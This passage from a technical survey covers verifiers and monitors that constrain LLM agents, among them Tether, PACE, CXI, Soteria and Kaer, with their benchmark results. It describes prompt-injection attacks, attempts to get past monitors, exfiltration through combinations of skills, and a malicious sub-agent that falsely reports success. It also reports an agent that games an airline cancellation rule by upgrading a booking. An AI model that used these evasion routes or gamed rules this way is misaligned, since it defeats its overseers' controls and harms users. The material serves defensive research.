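If several rules apply to an action, a denial overrides any number of approvals. A policy can include another with `require`, and no local rule can override the required policy's denials. Sistla and colleagues proved these properties in Lean 4, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof.

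### Proving that a policy keeps its invariants

The policy used in the tests has 24 rules and many lists of paths and addresses, so a loophole is easy to miss. To look for one, the designer specifies the policy, the starting state and a condition that must never occur. A language model then tries to write either a proof that no sequence of allowed actions leads to that condition, or an example of a sequence that does. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

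One invariant is that Secret data never enters the agent's working memory. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can change T, and the policy denies both if the source is Secret. When either is allowed, it replaces T with the maximum of T and the source's level. Both levels are at most Sensitive, so T stays at most Sensitive. By induction, this holds for a trace (a sequence of actions) of any length. A full proof must also show that labels follow the data, because otherwise a copy of a Secret file could pass as public.

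The researchers proved seven invariants for this policy, including that Secret data never goes to an outside host and that the agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

The payroll rule is harder to express because Tether's rules can compare labels and test whether an object belongs to a set, but cannot count the remaining backups. A designer could forbid deleting snap-18, but could not require that at least one of the two snapshots survive. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counts as an extension, along with support for several agents.

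### How Tether performed

The evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained only a harmless task, and others also contained a hidden attack. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

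| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether can model every action, because the researchers excluded the rest. They estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 per cent in LinuxArena require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a permitted code change is malicious. Another 36.3 per cent and 71.5 per cent, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but not follow in detail.

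The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs, so false alarms would probably be more frequent on unfamiliar work. Of the 74 false alarms in these tests, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 came from commands that incidentally opened confidential files, such as a search through all files.

The Lean proofs start from the abstract actions, so they do not cover mistakes in Isolate's translation. Isolate is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the Linux kernel, the network proxy and Lean. To find translation mistakes, the researchers generated random file operations and had a language model try to get past Tether. The model's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of the system, as the researchers fixed gaps such as the handling of hard links, which give one file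 a second name.

Sistla and colleagues do not report how much delay Tether adds. They recorded system calls with `strace`, which significantly slowed the experiments, and they expect an eBPF-based tracer to be faster.

### IntentOS: safe operations in any order

Another approach is to make each operation safe by itself and leave the combined result unchecked. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics*, do this in IntentOS, a modified Linux kernel designed mainly for speed. A program sends a request in ordinary language, for example to delete several files. A language model outside the kernel turns the request into a plan made of small kernel operations called micro-syscalls. The kernel carries out the plan and stores it, so a later request of the same kind does not need the model.

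The model may get the plan wrong, and any program can call the micro-syscalls directly in any order. Each micro-syscall therefore makes six kinds of check before carrying out its operation.

| What the operation checks | A call it would reject |
|---|---|
| Pointers from the program | An address inside the kernel's own memory |
| Existence | A file that is not there |
| Length, offset and overflow | A read beyond the end of a buffer |
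| Permission, capability or ownership | Ending another user's process |
| Resource limits | Opening more files than the process may have open |
| Combinations of flags | Two options that contradict each other |

Programs refer to kernel objects through handles and never receive the objects' addresses. Each operation must release any global lock before it returns, even if it fails, so an unusual order of calls cannot leave the kernel waiting for a lock that nobody will release. The kernel undoes any partial changes made by a failed operation. A separate check confirms that every loop in a new plan ends, but nothing checks whether the plan as a whole is acceptable.

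The reasoning is again inductive, though Wang and colleagues offer no formal proof. If a condition holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it still holds after any sequence of calls.

Across 31 requests and four models, an average of 98.38 per cent of the plans were correct. When the same models had to write new system calls from the kernel's source code, the figure was 66.74 per cent. A request to delete a batch of files took about 26 seconds when the model planned it and 4.4 milliseconds with a stored plan. In real applications, the optimized plans started background jobs up to 17.55 per cent faster and deleted files up to 6.97 per cent faster. The plans also worked on four Linux versions. None of these tests included an attack, so they support the claims about speed and convenience but not the claim of safety. The paper mentions seL4 only as a system to which the design could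 be extended.

### What separate checks can and cannot cover

Checks inside each operation work well for rules that the operation can enforce without knowing the rest of the plan. For example, they can keep kernel memory intact and prevent a process from using an object without permission. They can also limit a total if the kernel keeps the count, as it does for open files. They can enforce some rules about order too, because an operation can require a handle that only an earlier operation provides.

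The payroll rule is different because the six checks don't enforce it. The deletions of snap-17 and snap-18 both pass, since the objects exist and the agents have permission. To enforce the rule, a developer would have to make the deletion operation count the remaining backups and hold a lock until it finishes.

A plan that counts the backups in one micro-syscall and deletes snap-17 in the next would be unsafe because it allows a race. The kernel must release the lock between the two calls to prevent deadlock, so R could delete snap-18 after the count but before the plan deletes snap-17.

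The six checks do not cover information flow either. A program with permission to read a confidential file and open a network connection can send the file's contents over that connection, and nothing records where the data came from.

### When the recorded state is wrong

Every invariant check applies to a model of the system. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that an action has no side effects outside their model. If snap-18 is damaged but the record lists it as a valid backup, the verifier will allow M to delete snap-17, leaving payroll with no usable backup. The same happens if an administrator deletes snap-18 without using the verifier and nobody updates the record. The storage service could reduce this risk by reporting every change and testing backups regularly.

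Facts from outside the machine are harder to keep up to date. The rule about publishing vulnerabilities depends on whether another organization has released a fix. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* relies on the surrounding software to record such facts accurately.

Effects outside the machine are also hard to predict. Tether cannot try out a bank transfer the way it can try out a change to a file. Its proxy forwards a network request once the monitor has approved the actions up to that point. If the same command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the changes to files but cannot recall the request. Tether's model also does not include what the receiving server does next.

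### Combinations of permitted calls

An agent can also leak data through a series of calls, each harmless on its own. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives an example with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A user installs a research assistant that only reads files and a helper that only uses the network. Neither skill alone can send a file to a stranger, but an agent with both can.

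*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) searched 13,598 skills from the public collection ClawHub, all of which had passed individual checks, for combinations that break a safety rule. It found 612 that very probably do. In tests with nine pairings of an agent and a model, an average of 79.2 per cent of these combinations were exploitable. Checking each skill individually before installation therefore misses exploitable combinations.

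The usual approach is to label data and have the labels follow it, as AgenticOS also proposes. In *ChainCaps* (2026), each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go. Combining data from several sources cannot add a destination that the sources did not permit. If a user wants to release something despite these restrictions, the system requires a signed, single-use token. ChainCaps runs as a proxy between an agent and its tools. In its evaluation, the main obstacle was the quality of the manifests, the files that describe the tools, rather than speed.

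Labels have a practical advantage over a log of past actions. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon that searches such a log. To catch a confidential file that an agent copies several times before uploading it, Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each possible chain. With m ways to copy a file and chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is

```
m + m² + ... + mᵏ
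```

Tether needs only one upload rule for any number of copies, because each copy inherits the confidential file's label. Matching sequences of copies instead would take 120 patterns to cover three ways of copying and up to four copies in a row, and a fifth copy would evade them all. A simpler rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent read the confidential one, but it would also block harmless files.

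The disadvantage is that labels can spread until the agent can no longer do its job. Suppose M worked under Tether's test policy, where the snapshots were protected files that its task may change and the planted note was labelled Untrusted. Once M had read the note, T would be Untrusted and Tether would deny the deletion of either snapshot. This would stop the attack that steers M towards snap-18. M could still delete the cache, but that would raise free space only to 85 GB, well short of 120. None of the eleven abstract actions lowers T, although the researchers say such an action would be easy to add.

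Labels can also miss a leak when there is no data to label. Suppose a script reads a secret and creates an empty file only if the secret's first bit is 1. If no file appears, an observer learns that the bit is 0. Guaranteeing that such leaks cannot happen requires comparing runs with different secrets, but Tether monitors one run at a time. *ChainCaps* also does not cover hidden channels of this kind. The compiler described by Odersky and colleagues partly addresses this problem, because it can require code that handles classified data to have no side effects. It would reject the script before the script could create the file.

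## Forwarding an approved action and carrying it out

The verifier's approval may no longer be valid when the storage service acts on it, because the request, the state of the system or the sender's rights may have changed since the check. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the storage example, M could replace a harmless proposal in shared memory after the check, R could delete the other payroll snapshot, or the user could revoke M's authority a second before the deletion. A single protocol can deal with all three kinds of change.

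### A permit for one request in one state

When a proposal passes its checks, the verifier creates a permit with five fields:

```
permit = (number, digest of the request, state version, policy version, expiry time)
```

The digest covers the canonical bytes of the request, so any change to the request invalidates the permit. The policy version is a second counter that goes up whenever somebody changes an agent's capabilities or an invariant. If that counter is 3, the permit for M's deletion of snap-17 could be (1, digest of request n-41, 7, 3, 1030).

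The verifier sends the request and the permit to the storage service, and M never receives the permit. The storage service keeps the current value of both counters and a list of used permits. It then goes through these lines as one atomic step, so that no other request can change anything between the first line and the last:

```
if the permit is not from the verifier, has expired or is on the used list:  refuse
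if digest(request) ≠ permit.digest:                                          refuse
if either version in the permit is out of date:      return the request to the verifier
add the permit's number to the used list
carry out the request
increase the state version by 1
```

A service that handles one message at a time provides this kind of atomicity without any extra mechanism, because the next request has to wait. Surviving a crash halfway through a request is harder. As with proposals, a badge shows where the permit came from on one machine, and a signature can do so between machines.

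The race between M and R now ends differently:

| Event | State version | Payroll backups |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier issues permit 1 for M's deletion of snap-17 | 7 | 2 |
| Verifier issues permit 2 for R's deletion of snap-18 | 7 | 2 |
| Storage service accepts permit 1 and deletes snap-17 | 8 | 1 |
| Storage service finds version 7 in permit 2 and returns R's request | 8 | 1 |
| Verifier checks R's request at version 8 and denies it | 8 | 1 |

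R's request came back from the storage service rather than from R, so the verifier does not treat the request's nonce as a replay, but it should check the expiry time again.

With a single counter, any change to the volume makes every outstanding permit stale, even if it only affects the cache. This is safe but wasteful, and on a busy volume a request could go back and forth until it expires. The designer could instead give each group of objects its own counter and list in the permit the counters for everything the checks read. R's permit would then depend on the counter for payroll's backups but not on the one for the cache. The list has to be complete, because the race would be possible again if R's permit depended only on snap-18 itself.

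A simpler solution is for the verifier to handle one proposal at a time and wait for the storage service to finish before it checks the next. No agent's proposal could then invalidate another's approval. But one slow action would hold up every agent, and an administrator or a backup program could still change the volume between the check and the deletion. Checking the version number also catches those changes, as long as the storage service updates the number for them.

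### Binding the approval to an exact effect

A digest of the request is not always enough, because the same request can have different effects. A patch, for example, is a list of changes to source files, and its result depends on the version of the files it starts from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, or CXI, therefore ties each approval to an action manifest. The manifest includes the digest of the action, the state of its target, the identity it will run under, the policy version and the revision of the software that will carry it out. The gate admits a manifest m only if three conditions hold:

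```
Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)
```

`Fields` requires that each protected field, such as the tool or the target, get its value from a source authorized to set it. `Effects` requires that a patch, shell command or database query do exactly what a trusted validator approved. The validator approves a patch as a change from specific old contents to specific new contents, so the patch fails on any other starting version.

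`Invoke` concerns authorization for each event. Suppose an attacker writes in a log that an update failed, and the agent repeats an update that somebody had approved only once. The fields and the effect are still correct, but nobody has authorized a second update. CXI requires a separate capability for each event and consumes it in a ledger, which returns the lease that the tool needs to run. The ledger processes all attempts in a single order, so two simultaneous attempts to use the same capability cannot both succeed.

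A small test suggests that the conditions stop different attacks. The complete gate stopped all 20 prepared attacks and allowed all six legitimate actions. A version with field checks but no ledger stopped 10 of the attacks, and one with a ledger but no field gate stopped 8.

The larger tests recorded no unauthorized execution, although some of the proposed actions were unauthorized. Of the 240 actions that four open models wrote freely, 45 contained an unauthorized field and 16 were unauthorized events. In the ledger tests, which covered ten kinds of fault, 29 attempts to use a capability led to 19 rejections, two recognized repeats and no duplicate execution. These results confirm that the gate enforces its policy. They provide much less evidence about whether the policies and validators, which CXI's developer supplied, would suit another organization.

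The gate also does not make the agent competent. Of 400 programming tasks, agents completed 231 safely. In 73 of the others, the system could not parse the model's output; in 61, the effect was not authorized; and in 35, the agent carried out an authorized action that did not solve the task.

### Recomputing the decision before dispatch

A verifier may also have to rely on evidence that another component prepared, such as a record of where the data in a request came from. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the component that prepares this evidence from the one that accepts it. The first builds a graph of how data moved through the agent's earlier calls. If untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect, it proposes a restriction, usually blocking the call.

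PACE's verifier does not use this graph. It builds its own from the log and the current rules, and then works through ten conditions. Among other things, no other action may be in progress, the log must contain the exact proposal without an earlier decision, and both the state version and the policy version must be current. The restriction must cut every recorded path to the harmful effect, and the executor must be able to enforce it. If all ten conditions hold, the verifier issues a token:

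```
token = MAC(attempt number, sequence number, state version, policy version,
            digest of the proposal, digest of the restrictions)
```

Only the verifier and the executor have the key for this message authentication code (MAC), so the component that prepares the evidence cannot make a token. The executor marks the token as used with a compare-and-swap, which changes a stored value only if it still has the expected value, so if two copies of a token arrive together, one fails.

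Recomputation catches a false claim about the graph, but it does not catch an omission in the code that builds the graph or in the rules that label data, because both components use the same code and rules.

PACE also describes an information-flow race. An agent asks to read a shared file and send it over the network, and the file is harmless when the request is checked. Before the agent sends it, another call writes a secret into the file. The policy hasn't changed, so a token that contained only the policy version would still be valid, and the secret would leave the machine. The state version prevents this, provided that it covers the contents of files and not just their existence. PACE adds a global reservation, which stops any other checked action from starting until the current one has finished. This rules out the race, but agents have to wait for one another.

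The token, the reservation and the durable log are part of a hardened protocol that the researchers specified but did not include in the tested prototype. The prototype only rechecks the versions within one process. It can also apply a predefined repair to a rejected call and send the repaired call without checking it again, which reopens the gap between check and use.

The published results are therefore evidence for PACE's checks but not for its permits. On AgentDojo, the most successful attack on each of three models worked in 48.0, 99.8 and 100 per cent of cases without protection, and in 0, 5.1 and 8.1 per cent with PACE. Li and colleagues also ran a search that adapted its attacks to PACE's decisions, which reached 21 of 30 forbidden goals on the unprotected agent and none on the protected one. With only 30 cases, however, the true rate with PACE could be as high as 11 per cent.

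The effect on useful work is less clear. On the full test collections, the agent's score never fell by more than three points. On a smaller sample used to compare PACE's components, it fell from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent in one collection, AgentDyn.

### Recovering from a crash

If the machine loses power during a deletion, the storage service may be unable to determine on restart whether the snapshot still exists. How much it can establish depends on the order in which it writes its records. Under PACE's hardened protocol, the system saves a dispatch record to disk before it sends the action, and an outcome record afterwards.

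| When the crash happens | Records on disk | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dispatch record | Proposal, perhaps with an approval | The action never started, so the system can cancel it |
| Between the dispatch record and the action | Dispatch without outcome | Unknown |
| Between the action and the outcome record | Dispatch without outcome | Unknown |
| After the outcome record | Dispatch and outcome | The action finished |

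The records are identical in the two unknown cases, although the action happened in only one of them. The system may therefore pay a bill twice if it repeats the action, or leave the bill unpaid if it assumes success.

*Agent libOS* gives each operation a durable identity before the operation first contacts an outside service, and the operation keeps that identity through all later phases. After a crash, an unfinished operation remains pending or unknown, and the runtime never resends it automatically on restart. The runtime must not assume from a missing reply that nothing happened. It can ask the service for a receipt, if the service's interface supports this, and can mark the task as needing attention.

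M's deletion is an easy case, because the storage service can look for snap-17 on the disk. It should compare the snapshot's internal identifier as well as its name, since the backup service may have reused the name. Until the storage service has looked, the verifier should make the cautious assumption for each rule, counting snap-17 as gone for the payroll rule and the 40 GB as still occupied for free space.

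Nobody can look up an e-mail or a bank transfer in this way without the provider's help. Some providers accept an idempotency key, a value that stays the same when a client repeats a request, so that the provider carries out the request only once. PACE keeps this key separate from its attempt number, which is new for every attempt. Without the provider's help, a single-use permit guarantees only that the system starts an action at most once, not that the action takes effect exactly once. Neither PACE nor CXI claims to guarantee the latter.

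In *Agent libOS*'s own tests, all 33 tasks succeeded safely, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongful denials in the 119 cases checked for each. The developer also ran 42 trials with a real model. All 12 trials of standard workflows were safe and complete, and in a comparison of two ways of presenting tools, 13 of 15 runs were fully correct with each. The paper presents these figures as a description of one configuration, not as rates to expect elsewhere. The runtime is ordinary software whose trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the database and the host operating system. Like the prototypes of CXI and PACE, it does not run on a microkernel.

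### The audit record

The records that support recovery can also serve as an audit log. For each proposal, an auditor needs the signed request, the result of every check, the two version numbers, the permit and the outcome. The log should include denials too, because a series of denied attempts to delete the audit log may be the first sign of an injected instruction. *Agent libOS* adds the sensible rule that no log record counts as authority, so an attacker who inserts a record of an approval still cannot use it to get an action through.

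A chain of hashes, as in *Faramesh*, reveals a changed entry, but an auditor has to recompute the chain to check it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a Merkle tree instead. The system hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes together, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the system supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. The auditor combines these with the entry's own hash and compares the result with the root. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes, the size given in the paper. A similar proof shows that an older version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so nobody has rewritten the earlier entries.

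Zhang built this log into PunkGo, a Rust program that also checks each agent's permissions and limits its use of resources. A single component adds all entries, so they have a definite order. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions per second. That rate corresponds to 2.5 milliseconds per action, so the median may understate how long an action takes when the system is busy.

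PunkGo is called a kernel but runs as a process on a conventional operating system. An attacker with administrator rights could stop it, edit the stored entries and build a new tree with a valid root. Someone who had kept an earlier root on another machine could detect this, but PunkGo has no mechanism yet for sharing roots. On seL4, the log could be a separate program that only the verifier and the trusted core can call, so an attacker who controlled an agent could not reach it. An attacker who controlled the disk driver might still alter the stored entries, so it would also be useful there to keep a copy of the root on another machine.

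An unaltered log can also contain false entries. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records a hash that the agent itself submits. In the storage example, the storage service reports the deletion, so the entry does not depend on M's account.

### A time budget for one action

No one has measured the whole path from proposal to deletion on seL4, but published figures for its parts give a rough estimate.

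*safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) measured 249 processor cycles for a call on seL4 and 268 for the reply, on a 1.4 GHz ARM processor. A round trip therefore takes about 0.37 microseconds. M's deletion needs three round trips (M to the verifier, the verifier to the storage service, and the storage service to the disk driver), which take about 1.1 microseconds in total.

The nearest figure for signatures is 4.21 milliseconds, the time CONTINUITY took to verify a whole chain of signed envelopes in Python. This is probably a large overestimate for M's request, which has only one signature. For policy evaluation, Wu and colleagues' logical check averaged 0.44 milliseconds. PunkGo's median can serve as the estimate for the commit and the log entry. For the model, *Context-to-Execution Integrity* reports 9.3 to 15.3 seconds per request to hosted models on AgentDojo, including separate steps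 for reading the data and writing the action.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Messages between programs | 0.001 ms |
| Signature verification | 4.21 ms |
| Policy evaluation | 0.44 ms |
| Commit and log entry | 1.3 ms |
| All steps except the model | About 6 ms |
| Model inference | 9,300 to 15,300 ms |

These figures come from different machines and programs, and they leave out the time the disk needs for the deletion. Even so, the checks would have to be more than a hundred times slower to take a tenth as long as the model. A small model on the same machine might answer much faster, and the checks would then take a larger share of the time.

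The budget also shows where faster components would help. Xu and colleagues built a microkernel that separates programs through the Rust compiler's checks instead of hardware, which reduced a call and its reply from 517 cycles to 44. For M's deletion, this would save about one microsecond out of six milliseconds but add the compiler to the trusted computing base. The trade could be worthwhile if every small file operation went through the verifier, for example while an agent compiles a large program.

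If M's key service used the hardware TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested, one signature would take about 341 milliseconds. That would be more than 50 times as long as all the checks together, but less than 4 per cent of the time the model takes.

### What batching saves and what it weakens

Based on the budget, batching (handling several actions together) probably saves the most time on model calls. If M makes a separate model call for each of ten deletions, it spends at least 93 seconds waiting for the model and about 60 milliseconds on the checks. A single call that proposes all ten avoids most of that wait. The runtime can also sign the whole list once, and the storage service can save several log records in one disk write.

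Batching complicates the invariant check. If M submits the deletions of snap-17 and snap-18 as a batch, the verifier has to compute the state after the first deletion and check the second against that state, where the second deletion fails.

A single permit for the whole batch would lengthen the time between checking an action and carrying it out. The storage service would have to finish the batch before it accepted anything else, so other agents would wait and a revocation would take effect only at the end. The verifier could instead issue a permit for each action, with the version expected at that point (7, 8, 9 and so on). A revocation or a change by another agent would then make the remaining permits stale, and the verifier would check those actions again.

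The size of a batch must itself be authorized. CXI makes it part of the permission for the event, so text in a log file cannot turn one approved deletion into ten. Without this condition, an attacker could repeat an action whose fields and effect are acceptable.

Saving log records together is safe only if all the dispatch records reach the disk before the first action starts. If the service wrote them afterwards, a crash could leave files deleted with no record of the request. Even with complete records, a batch can stop partway through. If the seventh of ten deletions fails, six files are already gone, and the agent has to continue from a state it did not plan for.

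## Denial and replanning

How an agent should respond to a denial depends on which check failed. A misspelled field needs only a small correction, but no correction will make deleting the last payroll backup acceptable.

### Five reasons for a denial

| Reason | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | The request has two `target` fields | Correct it and send it with a new nonce |
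| Bad signature | The signature does not match M's public key | Stop and report |
| No authority | M asks to delete the audit log | Choose another action or ask for the right |
| Invariant broken | M asks to delete the last payroll backup | Choose another action |
| Stale state | M chose its action at version 7, and the state is now at version 8 | Read the state again and reconsider |

The runtime can correct some malformed requests itself, for example by adding a missing expiry time. If the target is misspelled, the model has to select the target again, because the runtime could delete the wrong object if it substituted the nearest name.

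The model cannot repair a bad signature, which may mean that someone altered the request in transit or that the keys are misconfigured. Resending the request could hide an attack, so the runtime should stop and notify a person.

If the verifier reports a reused nonce, the runtime should find out what happened to the first copy of the request, as it would after a crash, before it prepares a new one.

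The verifier can check a request based on an old state against the current state instead of refusing it, as it did with R's request in the race between M and R. That protects the invariants, but the action may have lost its purpose. Suppose M asks to delete the cache to gain 20 GB, and another agent has just freed 30 GB. The deletion breaks no rule but is no longer needed. If an outdated request is for a destructive action, it is safer to refuse it and let the model reconsider. The runtime must not just put the new version number into the old request.

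### The refused deletion of snap-18

After the deletion of snap-17, the volume has 100 GB free and the state is at version 8. M still needs 20 GB. It does not know the payroll rule and proposes deleting snap-18, which would bring the free space to 140 GB. The request is genuine and M has authority for the deletion, but the verifier computes that payroll would have no backup left. It returns this message:

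```
{"class":"invariant","request":"n-42","respond":"choose-other-action","rule":"payroll-has-backup","state":8}
```

On seL4, the message is the reply to M's call, and the runtime passes it on to the model. The only other object M may delete is the cache, so the next proposal is:

```
{"aud":"verifier-1","exp":1060,"nonce":"n-43","op":"delete","sender":"agent-M","state":8,"target":"cache"}
```

This request passes every check. The storage service deletes the cache, which brings free space to 125 GB and the state to version 9. M stops because it has reached its goal of 120 GB.

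If M had no right to delete the cache, no permitted action would free enough space. The correct result would then be a report that M cannot complete the task, with the payroll rule as the reason.

### Soteria: a verified plan to fall back on

M found the cache easily because it was the only option left. In a longer task, a refusal can leave an agent unable to work out how to continue. *Soteria* addresses this by having the agent write a plan and verifying it before the agent calls any tool.

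The plan is a small program that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that each call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a check fails, the planning model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. If no plan passes every check, the system continues with the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the unverified rules.

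A monitor also checks every call while the agent works. In the paper's example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip. When the agent tries to cancel without checking this, the monitor blocks the call and returns the broken rule with an instruction to make the check first. The agent can also see the remaining steps of its plan, so it can look for another branch. A stricter mode blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point and lists the available actions. This mode therefore blocks even harmless detours, such as looking up a second reservation at the user's request.

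The researchers tested the normal mode with four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 involving files, documents and the command line. A task counted as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 88.0 per cent on the airline tasks, compared with 56.0 per cent for the best alternative, and 90.4 per cent on the shop tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent. *Soteria* recorded no violations with any model, largely because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

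The advantage is smaller elsewhere. Opus succeeded on 18.6 per cent of the file and document tasks with *Soteria* and 11.6 per cent without a guard, but the unguarded agent completed 30.2 per cent if violations are ignored. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, *Soteria* averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, averaged 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 cents to 12.5 cents.

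### How much a denial should reveal

The word "denied" alone would not have been enough for M to determine whether to fix the request, choose another object or ask for more rights. But the extra detail in the denial can also help an attacker whose text has reached M's model.

If the verifier returns "no authority" for the audit log but "no such object" for an invented name, a compromised agent could discover which files exist by trying names. Returning the same answer in both cases prevents this. The payroll denial also reveals that snap-18 is the only backup left, which would be useful to someone planning to extort the company. M can already see this in the list of snapshots, but another agent might not have access to that list. A reasonable rule is to include in a denial only facts that the sender is already allowed to read.

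A refusal reveals information even when it gives no reason. If the verifier offers trial checks that do not carry out the action, an agent can find a secret spending limit by halving the range with each check, which takes at most 17 checks for a limit in whole dollars up to $100,000. Without trial checks, every guess below the limit would spend money, so probing would be expensive and easy to notice.

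An agent that knows a rule can also follow its wording while defeating its purpose. In one of *Soteria*'s comparison runs, a user asked an unguarded agent with the airline's rules in its prompt to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. Similarly, an agent with the right to create snapshots could respond to the payroll denial by creating an empty payroll snapshot and then deleting snap-18.

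Keeping the rule secret would only delay such a workaround. A better fix would be to tighten the invariant so that it counts only backups the storage service has tested. Like Wu and colleagues' guard, a verifier should withstand even a hostile model that knows every rule. The data behind a rule may still be worth keeping secret.

An attacker could give a file a name that reads as an instruction. If the verifier repeated that name in a denial, the model would receive the instruction from a trusted source. The verifier can avoid this by using only fixed codes and its own object identifiers in denials.

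### Kaer: failure reports without free text

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle in the opposite direction, to reports that untrusted agents send to a trusted planner. The planner is a language model that divides a task among agents and revises the plan when one fails. If a failed agent can explain the failure in free text, it can dictate the new plan. In the paper's example, a malicious coding agent gets the planner to run a script that sends access keys to an outside address.

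In Kaer, the failed agent can only choose entries from a fixed list of failure conditions, such as a missing input or a tool it has no permission to use. The planner receives the matching template, which also suggests repairs, and no other text from the agent. It can change the plan with seven operations:

- run a subtask again
- change its instruction
- change its permitted tools
- give it to another agent
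- insert a subtask
- remove a subtask
- change which earlier outputs a subtask receives

Completed subtasks stay as they are. Ordinary code checks the revised plan against the policies, and the user must authorize any capability outside the original task policy.

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark of 14 simulated tasks that require replanning and 14 attacker goals. They ran each system through 70 benign runs and 820 runs with one malicious agent. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Magentic-One has no defence against such attacks, while ControlValve fixes the permitted sequences of agents before the task starts.

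| System | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% |

The templates stop many attacks but also block useful information. For example, a failed agent cannot pass on the location of missing data, even if it has found it. The templates did not always reduce task completion, however. With the related model GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed 65.7 per cent of harmless tasks with templates and 60.0 per cent with free text.

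In most of the remaining attacks, the malicious agent claimed success instead of reporting a failure and hid its instructions in the output, which Kaer passed on to the next agent. In runs where the attacker always did this, a language model that checked each output raised the share of attacks stopped from 86.6 to 96.8 per cent.

A malicious agent can also choose a false entry from the list. By repeatedly reporting a missing input, it may get the planner to give it other agents' outputs. Kaer's policies and fixed number of repairs per task limit this but do not prevent it.

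If M's sub-agent N failed to clear the cache, N's report should reach M in a similarly restricted form. The verifier would still check M's next proposal, but it could not detect that N had influenced M's choice between two permitted deletions.

### Repairing a single value

Sometimes only one value in a request is wrong. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, record which sources each entry in an agent's long-term memory came from, and restrict sensitive actions that depend on untrusted ones. Their gate has five possible responses:

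- allow the call
- refuse it
- ask the user
- remove the untrusted text from the prompt and have the model try again
- replace only the unauthorized value and retry

If an attacker's text supplied the recipient of a payment, for example, the gate can replace it with the account number from a trusted bill. If no trusted value exists, the gate refuses the call.

Ouyang and Hou compared these responses on six pairings of a banking task with an attack, taken from AgentDojo. Every response they tested blocked all six attacks. With removal and retry, the agent completed four of the six user tasks, but the gate refused an average of 5.17 calls per run because the model often repeated the attacker's instruction. With value replacement, the agent completed five tasks and averaged 0.33 refused and 0.33 repaired calls per run. Six pairings are too few to establish a rate. The trusted values came from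 the benchmark's correct answers, so the test assumes a reliable source is available.

A verifier cannot replace a value in a signed proposal, because M's signature covers the original request. It can suggest the authorized value in the denial, and M's runtime can send a new request that goes through all the checks. A suggestion makes sense when only one value is acceptable, as with the account number on a bill. For snap-18, the verifier should leave the choice of another object to M.

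### Wrong refusals

The denials described so far were justified, but a check can also refuse a valid action. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this for shell commands. The test set contains 1,986 valid commands for 482 installed tools and 7,944 invalid ones, which have a nonexistent program name, broken syntax or an option the tool does not accept. The verifier uses the shell to check that the program exists and the syntax is correct, then compares the options with the tool's help pages.

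| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Program name only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program name and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also long options, such as `--force` | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also short options, except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The table shows a trade-off between catching invalid commands and refusing valid ones. The name and syntax checks make no wrong refusals, because they test exactly the property that makes such a command invalid. Comparing commands with the help pages catches many more errors but causes all 198 wrong refusals, each because the program failed to find a genuine option in the help text. Leaving out the ambiguous options appears to miss no errors only because the test set contains no invalid commands of that kind.

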